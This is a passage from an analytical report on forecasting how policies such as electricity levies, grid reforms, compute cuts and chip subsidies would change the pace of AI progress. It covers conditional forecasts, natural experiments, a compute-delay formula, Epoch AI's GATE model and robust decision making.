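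The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius (1859–1927) is a better test, because his forecast was a causal chain. People burn fossil fuels, the carbon dioxide warms the planet, and the warming affects human welfare. Arrhenius got the physics of the middle link right, and scientists still use his equation for how temperature depends on carbon dioxide. But he misjudged the other two links, which depended on how people and economies behave. He greatly underestimated how fast emissions would grow, and he expected warming to be good for people. Sinick points out that if governments had believed him and encouraged people to burn more fuel, they would have done harm. Correct physics would not have prevented this, because one link with the wrong sign reverses the sign of the whole chain.

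Norbert Wiener, a mathematician who helped found the study of automatic control, feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable and cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. No such crisis had come when Sinick reviewed the prediction nearly 50 years after Wiener's death. Sinick thought Wiener had relied on a single strong argument and neglected how markets adjust, such as by re-employing people in other jobs. Tetlock found that "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea, forecast worse than "foxes", who draw on many. But Wiener's larger mistake may have been his timing, and MIRI allowed that the unemployment might still come.

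Sometimes people can't tell even in hindsight whether a policy did more good than harm. Sinick couldn't tell whether China's one-child policy had helped or harmed the country's welfare. Fertility fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980, about when the policy began, and then to 1.63, so much of the later fall might have happened anyway. Having fewer children left families with more money to invest, but the policy also led to human rights violations and a surplus of men. Sinick guessed that the policy was bad on balance and expected the question to remain unclear even after further research.

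MIRI published its inquiry after examining only a few cases and drew no confident conclusions. Nearly all its findings come from the three cases above. Some of the other checks were very brief. Sinick's first reports on Arrhenius, on a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety and on the physicist Leo Szilard's secret patent for the nuclear chain reaction all date from the same Saturday afternoon. The inquiry is most useful for showing how a forecast can be wrong about policy even when its science is right.

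### Forecasting the difference a policy makes

Tetlock's experts predicted whether North Korea would acquire nuclear weapons. A government would rather know how much sanctions or a security guarantee would change that probability. Manifund's *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a funding proposal by the economist David Bernard, calls predictions of what will happen "state" forecasts and predictions of the effect of an action "impact" forecasts.

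Being good at forecasting distant outcomes doesn't guarantee being good at forecasting the effects of policies. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two forecasters in 1997. One gives North Korea's regime a 20% chance of surviving ten years and, if it survives, a 90% chance of going nuclear. The other gives it a 90% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 20% chance of going nuclear. Both arrive at an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea by 2007, so they would get identical scores. But if a policy guaranteed the regime's survival, the first forecaster should expect that chance to rise to 90%, and the second to only 20%. Scoring the overall forecast can't show which of them understands the policy's effect.

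The standard way to estimate a policy's effect is to use conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome if a stated policy or event occurs. Suppose a government wants to know whether a levy on the electricity that data centres use would delay some AI capability beyond 2030. The forecaster first defines the capability and deadline precisely enough that a stranger could judge whether the deadline was met. The forecaster then estimates the probability that the capability arrives in time if the levy passes and if it fails, and subtracts one from the other. As a check, the average of the two probabilities, weighted by the levy's chance of passing, should equal the forecaster's overall probability that the capability arrives in time.

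A policy's adoption is evidence about the world. Suppose investment in AI is equally likely to boom or slump over the next two years. In a boom, household electricity bills rise and the levy has an 80% chance of passing. In a slump, its chance of passing is 20%. Without the levy, the capability has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 after a boom and 30% after a slump. The levy lowers each of these chances by 10 percentage points.

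Anyone who learns that the levy has passed should now think a boom 80% likely. The probability of the capability given the levy is therefore

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%

and without the levy, when a slump is 80% likely, it is

0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 30% = 38%

Subtracting one conditional forecast from the other suggests that the levy makes the capability 14 percentage points more likely, although the levy makes the capability 10 points less likely in both a boom and a slump. Both forecasts are perfectly accurate, but they show what to expect after learning whether the levy has passed, and the government wanted to know what would happen if it passed the levy.

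One remedy is to ask for the two forecasts separately for a boom and for a slump, then take the difference in each case. That gives the correct answer here, minus 10 points, but it works only if the forecaster has thought of everything that affects both the policy and the outcome. Another is to choose conditions that reveal little else about the circumstances, such as a bill passing or failing by one vote. The circumstances are probably similar in both cases, so the two forecasts should differ mainly because of the bill.

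Neither remedy makes the estimate easy to check, because only one of the two conditions ever comes true and the other half of the comparison can't be scored. Sempere's *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* describes a related problem with warnings. If forecasters announce a high risk, people may act to reduce it. Asking for the risk "if nobody takes any measures" avoids this, but nobody can settle that question once someone has taken measures.

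### Conditional markets and trees

Conditional prediction markets make the same comparison with money. In one market, people trade a contract that pays $1 if the capability arrives by 2030, but the organiser cancels and refunds all trades if the levy fails. A second market offers the same contract but refunds all trades if the levy passes. The difference between the two prices is the traders' estimate of the levy's effect on the probability of arrival by 2030.

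Markets gather information from many people and give them a reason to be accurate, but they don't remove the problem that a policy's adoption is itself evidence about the outcome. In the example, well-informed traders would push the prices to 52 cents and 38 cents, because they would break even at those prices. Anyone who priced the contracts by the levy's true effect would lose money to those traders.

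An organiser could fix this by letting a lottery decide whether the levy passes and cancelling all trades whenever politicians decide instead. But if the lottery settled only one case in 20, traders would expect a refund 95% of the time and would have little reason to do research. Few governments would agree to such a lottery, either. A market on the effects of a law with a 5% chance of passing has the same problem even without a lottery, because it will probably refund everyone. Markets on very advanced AI are also distorted because, as Sempere notes, a bet that AI will bring unimaginable wealth is hardly worth winning if the winner would already be that rich.

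Conditional trees are instead used to work out which events to watch. The forecaster starts with the final question, looks for earlier events that would change the answer, and estimates the probability of each event and of the final outcome with and without it. Each branch can then split again. A tree also keeps the branches on which a stage fails, so unlike the staged estimates that Yudkowsky criticised, it doesn't treat one route as the only one.

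Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 43% chance of arriving by 2030 and is considering two questions for the tree. The first is whether a grid operator will deliver its first studies on time, which has a 60% chance. The forecast would be 45% if it does and 40% if it doesn't, an average change of 2.4 points. The second is whether AI systems will match human researchers on month-long projects by 2028, which has a 50% chance. The forecast would be 70% if they do and 16% if they don't, an average change of 27 points. The forecaster should therefore spend the next year tracking how well AI systems do on research projects. But the grid question may still matter more to a government that runs the grid and has no control over AI research, because the government can affect whether the studies are on time.

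### What trials show

Randomised trials are the best test of impact forecasts, because the control group shows what would have happened without the intervention. The largest collection of such forecasts, *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025), contains 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, 66 of which had results. People overestimated effects on average, but the average forecast was still a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, but expertise in the particular field didn't help. People who were more confident in their forecasts were less accurate.

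Individual forecasts are less accurate than the average of many forecasts. Otis's *Policy Choice and the Wisdom of Crowds* collected 9,295 forecasts from 863 academics about seven large experiments, on subjects from psychotherapy to COVID-19 vaccination. Individual academics identified the better of two policies 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Ranking two policies is a different task from judging the sign of a link, but the figure gives a rough sense of scale. If a forecaster had 65% confidence in each of three independent links, the formula for signs would give the whole chain a 51% chance of having the expected sign.

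Overoptimistic forecasts seem hard to correct. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* covers an intervention that had no detectable effect. Forecasters overestimated its effect, and information about a pilot didn't change their minds. Self-described experts in the area were particularly resistant to evidence that it didn't work. Many forecasts of a policy's indirect effects come from people who support or oppose the policy, and they may well be harder to persuade.

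Most of these forecasts are short-term. But in an experiment of the kind Bernard proposed, 511 people predicted the results of seven trials that had followed participants for at least five years. Experienced forecasters did better than academics, and both did better than the general public, though neither of those two groups consistently beat simple benchmarks. Giving some respondents advice on good forecasting, or details about the intervention or the place, didn't improve their accuracy.

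Long-run effects can also be forecast with a statistical method called the surrogate index. It estimates from existing data how short-run outcomes, such as school attendance after two years, relate to long-run ones, such as income after ten. It then applies that relationship to a new trial whose long-run results don't exist yet. In *Estimating long-term treatment effects*, Bernard, Jojo Lee and Victor Wang tested the method on nine trials in poorer countries and found that it tended to underestimate long-run effects, whereas people usually overestimate them.

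In a post for the research group Rethink Priorities, Bernard then measured how fast these errors grow with the forecast horizon. Because questions about distant years may be easier or harder than questions about near ones, he compared forecasts of the same result made from different distances, such as forecasts of income ten years after a deworming programme based on two years of data and on six. After he corrected for the bias, the errors grew gradually and roughly linearly over 20 years.

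To turn this into advice, Bernard treats each forecast as a noisy signal. A sensible reader who starts out expecting no effect should believe only part of it:

share to believe = prior variance / (prior variance + noise variance)

The prior variance measures how much effects vary in general, and the noise variance measures the forecast's typical squared error, which grows with the time horizon. In Bernard's summary, the share of a forecast that a reader should believe falls to 10% after 561 years. The same curve implies a share of about 86% at ten years and 76% at 20. The introduction to the same post gives 1,600 years instead of 561, and Bernard warns that the results are very sensitive to modelling choices, so neither figure is reliable. The slow growth in error over the first 20 years, however, is based on actual data.

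Applying the 86% figure to AI policy would be a mistake. The surrogate index starts from an intervention's first measured results, so it leaves out the earlier steps in the causal chain. The trials also gave cash, therapy or medicine to particular people while the economy around them stayed much the same. An electricity levy would change prices for everybody, and companies would respond by buying turbines, moving abroad or writing more efficient code.

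### Forecasts about AI

AI makes all of this harder. People define the terms differently, and Sempere's colleague Misha Yagudin recalled at least five definitions of human-level AI. Track records can also mislead. A catastrophe with a 2% chance each year will take 50 years on average to occur, and until it does, people who predicted 0% will score better than those who predicted 2%. Skilled forecasters may have learned to expect slow change, which usually helps them but can mislead them in a field that changes fast. They also disagree with one another. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expected more dramatic change from AI than the skilled forecasters the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for a tournament on existential risk.

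Sempere suspects that forecasters often don't consider the right hypothesis at all, since most observers, including MIRI, failed to foresee the rise of large language models. No method of combining probabilities can fix that. Some planners respond with robust decision making, which looks for policies that do tolerably well across many scenarios, but this still depends on someone thinking of the scenarios.

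In 2023, Metaculus, a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced technology, held a two-day workshop to forecast the effects of AI policies directly. The organisers wrote four scenarios for 2030. About 20 forecasters and AI specialists then identified developments that would lead to each, and forecast how policies might affect them. For policies on AI hardware, they estimated the chance that more than ten organisations would be at the forefront of AI in 2030. The median forecast was 51% with the policies and 68% without them.

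Each question had only five or six forecasts on average, so one or two people changing their minds could have moved a median by 17 points, the size of the gap. Metaculus asked readers not to treat the numbers as fully authoritative. The comparison also has the same weakness as the levy example, because governments are probably more likely to adopt strict hardware rules when AI looks more dangerous or more concentrated.

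The workshop also produced stories to illustrate its scenarios. In one, OpenAI developed GPT-5 in mid-2025, which was about right, and export controls had left China at least five years behind by 2026. ChinaTalk recently estimated the gap at six to seven months. Nobody gave the story a probability, so it doesn't count as a failed forecast, but the participants were closer on when GPT-5 would be developed than on what export controls would do.

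METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports a pilot study, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, that asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters about AI speeding up its own development. The main question was whether effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The specialists' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

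METR then asked for the same probability on the condition that AI systems outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The specialists' forecast barely changed, to 20.5%, while the superforecasters' rose from 8% to 18%. Most of the disagreement disappeared, so the two groups had differed mainly over how capable AI would become and much less over what would follow. A single consistent forecaster who went from 8% to 18% could give the condition a probability of at most 8/18, or 44%, because anything higher would push the overall figure above 8%. Group medians needn't follow this rule exactly.

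A conditional forecast is informative only if the condition could surprise some forecasters. Success on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, would not have changed either group's forecasts much, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027.

The two-year period in the main question can still start as late as January 2027, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. METR later estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate in October 2026, which makes the superforecasters' 8% look low. But that estimate covers only one company, and the rate is still below the question's threshold of three times.

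The groups disagreed much more about consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5% and the specialists' was above 18%. The gap remained even when both groups supposed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) found a similar pattern among other experts, who disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If AI progressed rapidly, they expected annual US growth of around 4%, and a fall in the share of adults in the labour force from 62% to 55% by 2050. They attributed only about half of that 7-point fall to AI.

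These disagreements are about what happens after AI progress, while this report covers the steps from a policy to AI progress. That is mildly encouraging, but the METR pilot had 18 participants, some of whose answers differed by several orders of magnitude. The participants also made forecasts conditional on test results, not on policies such as a chip subsidy or a visa rule.

AI systems might eventually take over some of this work. In a 2023 Metaculus tournament with 843 participants, OpenAI's GPT-4 was significantly less accurate than the median of the human crowd, and its forecasts were no better than answering 50% to every question. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so its score is a poor guide to current models' abilities. A good AI forecaster could answer thousands of conditional questions cheaply and estimate every branch of a tree too large for a human panel. But even accurate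 answers wouldn't necessarily measure a policy's effect. A perfect forecaster would still answer 52% and 38% to the questions about the electricity levy, unless it was asked to hold the state of the AI boom fixed.

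## What can models and natural experiments add?

Forecasting how an electricity levy will affect AI requires many judgements about prices, turbines, chips and research. A quantitative model separates these judgements, so others can check each one and replace it if they disagree. Some of the evidence can come from natural experiments, in which a policy applies to some places or companies but not to similar ones, for reasons that have little to do with the outcome.

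### Building an estimate

Analysts usually start with a causal diagram, which helps them choose what to compare. To find out whether a quick grid connection helps an AI lab, they should compare labs with similar funding, since a rich lab can both connect sooner and hire better researchers. But comparing only labs with similar compute would hide most of the effect, because a grid connection helps a lab mainly by giving it more compute.

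The analyst then looks for evidence on each arrow. Grid operators keep records of how long projects wait, and published test scores help relate compute to capability. Where there is no data, the analyst has to ask experts. Either way, each estimate should be a range of values with probabilities, because a single best guess would hide how weak some of the evidence is.

A Monte Carlo simulation combines the links by drawing a random value for each one from its range, calculating the final effect, and repeating this thousands of times. For a simple chain, it gives the same answer as multiplying by hand. It is more useful when the chain has shortages, upper limits or several links that share a cause.

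Suppose a reform gives labs between 4% and 8% more electricity from the grid, with every value in between equally likely. Only 30% to 70% of that is a real addition, because on-site turbines would have supplied the rest. A memory shortage also has a 50% chance of leaving the extra power with no chips to run. The average gain in compute across the simulated futures is 1.5%, but a minister who hears only that figure will be misled, because half the futures have no gain and the other half have an average gain of 3%.

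Finally, the analyst works out which link causes most of the uncertainty. In this example, learning in advance whether memory will be in short supply would remove 84% of the variance, on average. Learning the exact amount of extra grid power would remove only 3%, and learning how much the turbines would have supplied would remove less than 5%.

### Difference-in-differences

Economists often analyse natural experiments with difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a policy affected with the change in a group that it didn't. They have used it to estimate how the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, affected employment. They could also use it to compare the regional grid operators that responded to the same federal orders with different rules.

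Suppose region A adopts faster connection studies and region B keeps the old process. Each starts with 2 gigawatts of data centres, and three years later A has 5 and B has 4. B's growth of 2 gigawatts is an estimate of how much the AI boom would have added in A without the reform. A grew by 3 gigawatts, so the reform's estimated effect is 1 gigawatt.

The subtraction works only if both regions would have grown by the same amount without the reform. Nobody can observe that, so analysts check whether the two grew by similar amounts in earlier years. Even if they did, they might have diverged afterwards without the reform, for example if A reformed its process because it expected a rush of data centres.

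The result can also be wrong for the country even when it is correct for a region. Suppose the reform's only effect was that developers moved half a gigawatt of projects from B to A. Without it, each region would have had 4.5 gigawatts, so the national total would have been 9 either way. The method still gives a gain of 1 gigawatt, because it counts the move once as A's gain and again as B's loss. This is a serious problem for estimating the pace of AI worldwide, since the region a data centre is in hardly affects progress at the frontier.

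A small policy may also work differently from a large one. One region can order more turbines without affecting their price, but if every region does so, the price rises and some orders go unfilled. A policy's effect can also change over time. A study of years when memory was scarce will find that extra power adds little compute, but this will no longer hold once memory is plentiful.

The last link, from compute to better AI, has almost no unaffected comparison group. Chinese labs follow American ones closely, and American labs learn from one another, so a policy that speeds up one company soon speeds up its rivals. Difference-in-differences would therefore underestimate the effect. The method works best for the early links, such as how many megawatts a reform connects, and the rest of the estimate has to come from a model.

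### The delay formula

One such model is simple enough to derive in a few lines. Suppose a lab's effective compute grows *G*-fold every year. A policy then cuts it once to a fraction *f* of what it would have been, after which growth continues at the old rate. The lab regains any given level *d* years late, when growth has made up for the cut:

f × G^d = 1

Taking logarithms gives

d = ln(1/f) / ln(G)

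The delay is the same for every later milestone, because the lab stays the same distance behind its old path.

If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms don't improve, *G* is 4 and halving compute costs exactly six months. But algorithms do improve. At Epoch AI's central estimate of sixfold a year, *G* is 4 × 6 = 24, and halving compute costs 2.6 months. (A doubling of compute equals about four and a half months of algorithmic progress alone. The delay here is shorter because compute is growing at the same time.)

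| One-off cut in compute | Delay if G = 4 | Delay if G = 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 weeks | 12 days |
| 50% | 6 months | 2.6 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 5.2 months |
| 90% | 20 months | 8.7 months |

Large cuts in compute delay progress surprisingly little. ChinaTalk uses the same logic to argue that American labs could give up a big share of their compute and fall back less than people expect. The formula also applies to increases in compute. In the futures where the grid reform raises compute by 3%, AI progress comes three days sooner if *G* is 24 and eight days sooner if *G* is 4.

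The fourfold growth in compute was only an illustration, but it is close to recent growth in spending. Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing threefold a year. Compute probably grows somewhat faster than spending, because a dollar buys more computation each year. But some of the money pays for answering customers' queries, which doesn't directly improve the next model.

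The growth rate of compute has little effect on the estimated delay. With sixfold algorithmic gains a year, halving compute delays progress by 2.9 months if compute grows threefold a year and by 2.3 months if it grows sixfold. The rate of algorithmic progress is much more uncertain, and so is the assumption that a cut in compute would leave it unchanged.

### How much is due to algorithms?

To get its sixfold figure, Epoch AI first combined the results of 38 benchmarks into one capability score for each of 179 models. It then assumed that

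capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

where *k* measures how much capability extra compute buys and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms. Compute and algorithms usually improve together, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart. Epoch AI therefore estimated *k* from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models in each family differ in size but share the same training recipe. Whatever improvement compute couldn't explain, it attributed to algorithms.

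The frontier rose by about 0.55 points a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Algorithms accounted for about 0.3 points of that, a little over half. But the three families gave different values of *k*. The LLaMA 2 models imply that algorithms get four times more efficient each year, and the LLaMA 3.1 models imply twentyfold. Epoch AI couldn't explain the difference and trusts the LLaMA 3.1 figure less. Its full range is from no improvement to fiftyfold, so algorithms' share of progress could be under a fifth or about nine-tenths. If compute grows fourfold a year, halving it would delay progress by six months at the low end of that range and by about seven weeks at the high end.

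More recent evidence suggests that algorithms account for a large share of AI progress. Kaplan reports that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Outside estimates of the compute used had typically been too high. Analysts who overestimate the compute used to train new models will attribute to compute gains that came from algorithms.

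Kaplan's comparison also shows how much models can improve at nearly the same pretraining loss. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Much of o1's advantage therefore came after pretraining. Reinforcement learning uses compute too, so that advantage can't be credited to algorithms alone.

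The calculation also assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a made-up example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A lab that had to go back to small runs would lose most of the technique's benefit as well as the compute. The delay formula leaves out the lost efficiency, so it may underestimate the delay from very deep cuts in compute. If compute were only halved, the lost efficiency would probably be small.

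### If algorithms need compute

Even a perfect estimate of how much progress comes from algorithms wouldn't be enough to predict the effect of a cut in compute, because researchers use compute to find better algorithms. Kaplan, who credits algorithms with most of the recent progress, also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If both claims are right, the share of progress that comes directly from compute is much smaller than the share that would be lost without it.

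Whitfill and colleagues put this into an equation. If *A* is the quality of algorithms and *E* is the compute that a lab uses for experiments, then

rate of change of A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where λ measures how much extra experiments help and β measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. After a while, algorithms improve at a rate proportional to the growth of experimental compute. If that compute stopped growing, algorithmic progress would dwindle.

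This changes the answer for a one-off cut. When compute grows fourfold a year, halving it returns a lab to the compute it had six months earlier. At first the lab keeps the algorithms it has already found, so it is only 2.6 months behind overall. But it now runs each experiment six months later than it would have, so its algorithms gradually fall behind too, until the whole delay is six months. The final delay therefore doesn't depend on the sixfold rate of algorithmic progress. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that this kind of adjustment is half complete within months.

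The equation leaves out researchers, which makes it an extreme case. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models the rate of software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Halving research compute then slows software progress by 27%. If labour grows as fast as compute and isn't affected by the cut, the delay from halving all compute settles at about four months. As AI systems do more of the research, however, more of the labour also depends on compute, and the delay rises back towards six months.

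Tadepalli was responding to METR's estimate that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and Tadepalli calculates that allowing for this brings AI's share below 50%. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident the acceleration didn't come from faster growth in training compute. But a lab can use much more compute for experiments while barely increasing its training compute. A cap on the size of training runs would not limit those experiments, so Tadepalli's argument favours limits on research compute.

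The delay formula also assumes that growth stays constant. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted results it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. If a lab's progress has doubled in speed, as METR thinks Anthropic's has, a halving initially delays it by 1.3 months instead of 2.6. The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that METR's estimates run from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 when other labs' models are included.

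The formula doesn't apply to a policy that lowers the growth rate of compute, because the lab then falls further behind every year. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, if growth slows permanently from fourfold to twofold a year, every later step in capability takes twice as long. They also modeled a milder scenario, based on OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. In this scenario, AI systems that complete month-long tasks 50% of the time arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and systems that complete them 80% of the time arrive seven years later than they would on the simple trend.

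They tested the theory on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, which come in several sizes built with the same algorithms. As predicted, time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, and a single slope explained about 91% of the variation. They don't consider this decisive, because there were only two families and the relationship levelled off slightly among the largest models. The test also covers only the link from training compute to capability. It provides little evidence on whether compute limits the search for better algorithms, which determines whether a lasting slowdown would delay progress by months or years.

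### GATE, a model with feedback

The calculations so far treat the growth of compute as given. But companies buy more compute when AI earns more money, so a policy that delays a profitable AI model also delays the investment it would have attracted. Capturing this effect requires an integrated assessment model, which connects models of separate systems so that each can affect the others. Such models are best known from climate economics. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) connects AI and the world economy in this way.

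The model has three parts. The first turns spending on chips, chip factories, data centres and research into effective compute. The second turns effective compute into automation. Training compute determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute for running models determines how much of that work gets done. The third calculates what automation adds to economic output. Some of that output goes back into AI, and the cycle starts again.

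Users of the model enter assumptions, and it calculates yearly paths for output, consumption, investment, automation and the split of compute between training and running models. Epoch AI says the crucial assumptions include how well AI can replace human work, the returns on research spending, the cost of expanding capacity quickly, the physical limits of hardware, and the effective compute needed for full automation.

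Nobody knows to within a factor of 1,000 how much effective compute full automation requires. By a rough estimate from the delay formula, a requirement 1,000 times higher would postpone full automation by just over two years if *G* stays at 24, and by five years if *G* is 4. The costs of rapid expansion then matter because they determine how long such growth can last. A user who changes these two settings can probably move the date of full automation by more than any grid reform would.

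The model is a poor fit for many of the policies discussed here. It assumes a planner who invests for the good of all consumers and, in the basic version, knows the future. Such a planner already invests the ideal amount, so there is no underinvestment for a subsidy to correct. Epoch AI therefore offers one optional setting in which the planner undervalues research, and another in which investors are unsure what AI will be able to do and learn as they go. The model also leaves out data as an input and productivity growth outside AI, so it has no obvious way to include a medical advance that made workers healthier.

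*GATE* is more useful for comparing scenarios than for predicting. A user can run it with and without a 20% rise in the cost of compute, keep every other setting the same, and see how much the feedback adds to the initial effect. Repeating the comparison under very different settings gives the user some reason to believe the answer if it stays similar, or at least shows which assumption its sign depends on if it changes sign.

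### Robust decision making

Sometimes a model's settings are so uncertain that no single forecast deserves much trust. For such cases, Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, suggested looking for actions today that would turn out acceptably in many different futures, instead of trying to predict which future will happen. They call uncertainty "deep" when people don't know, or can't agree on, which model describes the world, how likely its possible inputs are, or how good the outcomes would be. They thought failed predictions, including, in their view, *The Limits to Growth*, had discouraged governments from analysing the long term at all.

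The analyst lists the actions a government could take, the uncertainties it can't control, the measures for judging the results, and the relationships that connect them. For a grid policy, the uncertainties might include the supply of memory and when AI automates AI research, and the measures might include the pace of AI and household electricity bills. The delay formula or a larger model could supply the relationships. A computer then generates hundreds to millions of scenarios and searches for those in which a proposed policy fails. People use those failures to design a better policy, which the computer tests in the same way.

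The book's worked example is sustainable development in the twenty-first century. A group of RAND experts stood in for the opposing sides of the debate, and a simple model of the economy, population and environment generated the futures. Lempert and colleagues first tried fixed near-term strategies, ranging from staying the course to a crash effort to cut pollution. None was robust, because a strategy that looked good in one future, or by a measure that emphasised growth in rich countries, could look bad in another future or by a measure that gave more weight to the environment. They then tried strategies that set an early environmental milestone and adjusted to events. They settled on one called Safety Valve, which relaxes the milestone if meeting it costs too much. They also looked for the futures in which Safety Valve did worst, and tested it against surprises.

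A small example shows both the reasoning and what critics dislike about it. A government must decide whether to build power lines for data centres before it knows whether demand will boom or stall. The table gives the net benefit in billions of dollars. Regret is the difference between a policy's result and the best result available in the same future.

| Policy | Demand booms | Demand stalls | Largest regret |
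|---|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 10 | −6 | 6 |
| Build nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Build in stages | 7 | −1 | 3 |

Building in stages isn't the best policy in either future, but it is never far from the best, so it is the robust choice.

Many decision theorists object that this still assumes probabilities without stating them. Building in stages has the highest average benefit if the chance of a boom is between 12.5% and 62.5%. A government that chooses it while believing a boom is 80% likely gives up money on average, and one with no view about the probability acts as though it believed the chance was in that range. A defender can reply that the range is useful because two ministers who put the chance of a boom at 20% and 60% should choose the same policy, so they can stop arguing about the probability.

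Regret also depends on which options are compared. Suppose someone proposes a very large scheme that gains 20 in a boom and loses 20 otherwise. Its largest regret is 20, so nobody choosing by regret would pick it. But adding it to the list raises the largest regret to 13 for building in stages and to 10 for building everything now, which makes building everything now look like the more robust choice. Lempert and colleagues don't require anyone to minimise the largest regret, and they look at performance across the whole range of futures. Still, any method that judges policies against the best alternative has this problem to some extent, and lobbyists could exploit it.

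A more practical worry is that the scenarios contain only what people thought to include. If an analyst in 2022 had assumed that AI improves only through larger training runs, none of the scenarios would have included reasoning models, however many the analyst generated.

Robust strategies also tend to rely on later adjustments, which can come too late. If AI research becomes automated before the second stage of power lines is finished, the staged plan will have affected that transition in the same way as a decision to build less.

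## Does the location of chip factories change the pace of AI?

A policy of waiting and adjusting later works poorly for chip factories, or fabs, because governments have to commit money years before the first chip comes out. By then, AI may need something else. But some forecasts about fabs are old enough to check now, including a 2012 argument about how fabs affect AI.

### The 2012 argument

In *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), Gwern Branwen asked whether governments could delay brain emulation by regulating chip factories (fabs). Brain emulation means simulating a human brain on a computer in enough detail that the simulation thinks as the person did. Branwen reasoned that this would need enormous computing power, which would arrive only if Moore's law continued, with the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. Moore's law depends on selling huge numbers of cheap processors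 from ever more advanced fabs. Fabs are few, expensive and hard to hide, so governments acting together could regulate them to slow Moore's law and thereby delay brain emulation.

Branwen expected a different effect on AI that programmers build from scratch. Such AI might need as much hardware as a brain emulation, or far less if someone found efficient algorithms. Slower chips would therefore make AI built from scratch more likely to come first. Branwen argued only that slowing chip progress might work, not that governments should do it. Berglas had earlier proposed banning faster chips to deprive all AI of computing power, but later stopped believing that hardware restrictions could work.

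The claim that few companies can make advanced chips has held up best. Branwen cited a count of 20 manufacturers at the 130-nanometre generation and five at the newer 22- or 20-nanometre generation. *Technology Rivalry and Resilience Under Trade Disruptions* (Miao, 2024) finds that no new companies enter advanced chipmaking and that those that leave rarely return.

Branwen was less accurate about costs. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion by 2010, and Branwen thought a leading one might pass $100 billion in the 2020s or 2030s. The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026) reports that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) plans to build a $22.6 billion fab in Texas. TSMC is the largest maker of chips that other firms design, and its biggest customer is Nvidia, which designs most AI chips.

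The essay also cited an analyst who expected high costs to stop Moore's law from driving mass production after 2014, and an economic model that put the slowdown between 2015 and 2025. But TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. These forecasters saw that fabs would get more expensive but underestimated what buyers would pay. TSMC reported a gross margin of 67.7% in its *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

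The link from chips to AI turned out stronger than Branwen expected, but for AI built from scratch, which uses vast amounts of compute, rather than for brain emulation, which nobody has achieved for a human brain. Slower chip progress would now delay the kind of AI that Branwen thought might overtake emulation. The last claim, that governments could steer chip progress by regulating fabs worldwide, remains untested, and Branwen thought China would probably never agree to such regulation.

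### From subsidy to hiring

Governments have mostly paid companies to build chip factories. The US CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provides $52.7 billion, including $39 billion to build and modernise these factories. It also created a tax credit worth 25% of what companies invest in them, and Congress later raised the rate to 35%. To change the pace of AI, this money has to cause investment that would not have happened anyway. The investment then has to produce working factories, the factories have to increase the world's supply of AI chips, and AI developers have to use those chips to make better models.

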